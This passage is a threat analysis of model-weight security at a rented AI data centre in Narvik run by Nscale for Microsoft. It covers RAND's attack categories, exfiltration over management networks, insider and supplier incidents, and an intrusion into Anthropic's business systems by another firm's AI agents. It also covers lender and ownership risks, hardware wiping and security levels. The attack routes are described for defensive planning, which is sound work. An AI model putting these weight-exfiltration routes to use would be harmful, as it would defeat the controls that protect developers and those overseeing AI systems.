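Microsoft's own sites share many of the same weaknesses. According to SecurityWeek, a report by Lava Labs found that the fast networks inside AI data centres are often unencrypted and poorly monitored, and that management controllers and firmware tools give a great deal of control to whoever can use them. Microsoft would face these problems in any building with similar equipment. Azure also failed one of the checks by Nanos and colleagues because its Nvidia driver was older than the minimum safe version.

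The argument from Microsoft's audits is weaker. Nscale's president, Nidhi Chappell, came from Microsoft, so Nscale should know what Microsoft expects. But no published audit is known to cover Narvik, and an audit is more likely to reveal a missing rule than a bribed technician.

### RAND's attack routes with and without a landlord

RAND sorted its 38 attack methods into nine categories but did not compare owned sites with rented ones, so the last two columns of the table are inferences. They compare Narvik with a Microsoft-owned site of the same size and assume that Microsoft rents bare metal and keeps the keys.

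| Category | Example | Effect of the landlord | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a known flaw before anyone fixes it | Slightly more risk | Nscale may decide when firmware gets updates |
| Stealing logins | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | More risk | Nscale's administrators become targets too |
| Breaking the access system itself | Finding a flaw in its encryption | Little change | Microsoft can use the same key service everywhere |
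| Going round the main defences | Finding a less secure way in | More risk | Nscale may control the management controllers |
| Attacks specific to AI | Training a copy on the model's answers | No change | The thief uses the public service |
| Eavesdropping and leaked signals | Tapping a cable | More risk | Nscale may run the switches |
| Physical access | Planting a device | More risk | Nscale and its partners control the doors and repairs |
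| Suppliers | Attacking a company that services the site | More risk | Nscale, Nordscale and their contractors join the chain |
| Bribery, extortion and planted staff | Paying a technician | More risk | Microsoft does not choose the staff |

Renting could reduce the risk in one respect. If Microsoft alone holds the keys and Nscale alone handles the hardware, a thief may need an accomplice in each company. Microsoft separates these jobs at its own sites too, so the gain is probably small.

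Most of the risk that Nscale adds as landlord is in the categories that experts understand least. RAND's experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking, but gave very different answers about eavesdropping, physical access, suppliers and human spies. They agreed, however, that insiders were a serious danger.

A thief also has to get the copy out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that weights could be sent out through the network that administrators use to manage the machines, as well as through the main one. At one gigabit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours. If Nscale ran the management network at Narvik and Microsoft did not monitor it, Microsoft might miss the transfer.

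### Incidents involving suppliers and insiders

Trusted outsiders have leaked weights before. Meta had shared its 2023 model with approved researchers before it appeared online, and in 2024 Mistral's chief executive blamed a leak of its model on an employee of an early customer. Both developers had given out copies, so these cases are only a partial guide to the risk from Nscale, which should never receive a readable copy as a landlord.

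| Incident | Way in | What the intruder reached | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of an early customer | A private model | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2022 | An account with limited access | Some source code | None reported |
| Neocloud tests, 2026 | Old software and wrong settings | Information about other customers | None reported |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Third-party business software | Business records and internal messages | No |

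In the neocloud tests, the information belonged to customers including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. The testers also ran their own code on a second customer account, which they owned. They reported the flaws privately and waited for the providers to fix them before publishing.

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to the security company Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through third-party software and found salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic confirmed limited access, which exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents did not reach weights, source code or conversations with Claude.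 Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for security researchers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

This incident supports both sides. Outsiders got in through a supplier's software but did not get from the business systems to the weights. At Narvik, a similar intrusion into Nscale's repair or visitor system might not reveal weights directly, but it could help a thief create a false repair ticket and use it to enter the data centre.

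There is no known case of a data centre technician stealing a private model, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. RAND found that most campaigns by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-funded states.

### Nscale's debt as a security problem

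Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, reports that Nscale's debt grew about fortyfold, from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion on 30 September. According to EconoTimes, Nscale's auditor had not checked the September figure or the estimated nine-month loss of $1.69 billion.

Nscale looks unlikely to run out of money immediately. EconoTimes reports that it had $3.58 billion in cash and an operating loss of $837.5 million over nine months. At that rate, the cash would cover about three years of losses. Construction is the greater strain, since Nscale needs at least $30 billion more for Anthropic's campus alone. It has told investors that it will need additional capital.

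Nscale also depends heavily on Nvidia, which has committed $2 billion of more than $3 billion in convertible loans, which can turn into shares. Dina cites a report by The Information that Nscale's deals depend on Nvidia continuing to invest at its current pace. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the day Nscale filed its November figures, and investors expected the company to make fewer deals.

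If Nscale ran short of money, its security could weaken well before it went bankrupt. It might leave a guard's post empty, keep fewer spare parts or lose the engineers who install urgent updates. Staff who expect to lose their jobs may also be easier to bribe. There is no evidence that any of this has happened at Narvik, but Microsoft would have good reason to inspect the site more often if Nscale's finances got worse.

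### If lenders enforce their claims

Some of Nscale's lenders have a claim over its GPUs. On 12 February, Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan "backed by GPUs" for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. Funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the loan. Nscale has other sites in Norway, so it is unclear whether this loan covers any machines at Narvik. It is also unclear what the banks behind the separate $790 million Narvik loan could take if Nscale defaulted.

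Lenders would probably want to keep the machines running. At the estimated contract price, Microsoft pays about $24,000 a year for each GPU at Narvik, while the machines cost roughly $63,000 per GPU new. Todorova (2026) warns that GPUs may lose value faster than lenders expect. A lender would therefore usually gain more from Microsoft's payments than from selling used equipment, and would look for another company to take over the site and the contract.

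A quiet handover of this kind could be more dangerous for the weights than someone taking the machines away. Unplugging a machine clears its GPUs' memory, and its drives should hold only encrypted data. If the machine stays on, the weights remain readable in its memory while new managers take over Nscale's administrator accounts, door system and staff. The guards and technicians might change within weeks.

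Microsoft could limit this risk by agreeing with the lenders in advance that it would get warning of any takeover, time to remove its models and a right to reject an unsuitable operator. It is unclear whether Microsoft has such an agreement. In an emergency, it could shut the machines down remotely and refuse to release the keys again, which would make the weights safer but might interrupt service for its European customers.

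### If Nscale changes hands

A new owner could replace Nscale's managers and contractors without changing the Microsoft agreement. Nscale plans to sell shares to the public, and Rijo reports that every ordinary share will carry one vote. Nvidia alone will hold a separate class of non-voting shares.

RAND's list of attack methods includes pressure through an organisation's owners or partners, and its measures for SL4 include vetting investors. Such vetting would be difficult at a landlord whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Microsoft could still ask for notice when anyone gains a large stake, and for a right to leave if control passes to an owner it does not trust. The public summaries of the contract do not mention either right.

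### What would Nscale have to wipe when the term ends?

The original Narvik agreement lasts five years, so its first GPUs could become available to another customer from about 2031. Nscale probably owns them and will want to rent them out again or sell them. Deleting the model's files would not be enough, because traces of Microsoft's work could remain in many other places:

- **Drives and backups:** Microsoft should destroy the keys, then erase the drives or have someone shred them. This includes shared storage and drives from trays that failed earlier.
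- **Memory:** A complete loss of power clears the main memory and the GPUs.
- **Security chips:** Microsoft should remove any keys and take the machine off the list that can receive new ones.
- **Management controllers:** Nscale should delete accounts, settings and logs, and reinstall the firmware.
- **Network cards and switches:** These can hold passwords, settings and sometimes copies of traffic.
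- **Monitoring systems:** Logs outside the racks may contain customers' prompts or details of how Microsoft serves its models.

Nvidia's BlueField network cards each contain a small computer with its own operating system, and Nanos and colleagues point out that changes to it survive when an operator wipes the server. They found at least one machine where a customer could reach this computer from the server, which should be impossible on a properly configured cluster. If every tray for Microsoft's original order had one such card, Nscale would have to clean about 13,000 of these computers as well as the servers.

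Wiping also protects whoever uses the machines next. A tenant with full control of a server could leave altered firmware behind to spy on the next tenant. Microsoft will probably get new machines at Narvik, but a replacement tray might have come from another customer's site, and it would need the same wiping before it received any weights.

Microsoft is unlikely to rely only on Nscale's word that the job is done. It could destroy the drives itself and pay Nscale for them, which would cost little compared with the contract. The firmware is harder to check, and Microsoft would need either signed evidence from the hardware or its own staff on site.

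### Which security level could Narvik meet?

SL2 looks achievable with ordinary good practice, but it is the wrong target for a private frontier model in a rented building. RAND left insiders out of the threats SL2 should stop, and insiders account for much of the risk a landlord adds.

SL3 is plausible if at least the following assumptions are true:

- Microsoft runs the operating system and key service, and Nscale has no account on machines that hold weights.
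- Everyone who can open a rack passes checks as strict as Microsoft's own.
- No drive ever holds unencrypted weights, and Microsoft checks each new tray before using it.
- Staff regularly search the halls for unauthorised devices, and outside testers try to break into the building as well as the network.

Microsoft could secure all of these through its contract, but there is no public evidence that it has. If Nscale's administrators could sign in to the machines, SL3 would be much harder to justify.

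Narvik is unlikely to meet SL4. RAND's list for that level includes confidential computing, which the GB300 racks probably do not fully support. It also includes four independent layers of security and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to copy out. The Rubin racks could meet the confidential computing requirement, but Microsoft and Nscale would still have to meet the others.

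An ordinary cloud site cannot meet SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes cutting the protected network off from all outside networks and having two people present whenever anyone enters the secure area. The organisation would also have to pass its security requirements down to subcontractors. In August 2026 RAND argued that companies could use existing technology to build SL5 sites for serving models, but those sites would have fixed software and few outside connections, which would not suit a busy Azure service.

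Microsoft might not reach SL4 in its own buildings either. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading AI labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She had to estimate because the labs do not publish their levels. If she is roughly right, a well-run data centre at Narvik could be as secure as many of the places that already hold private weights.
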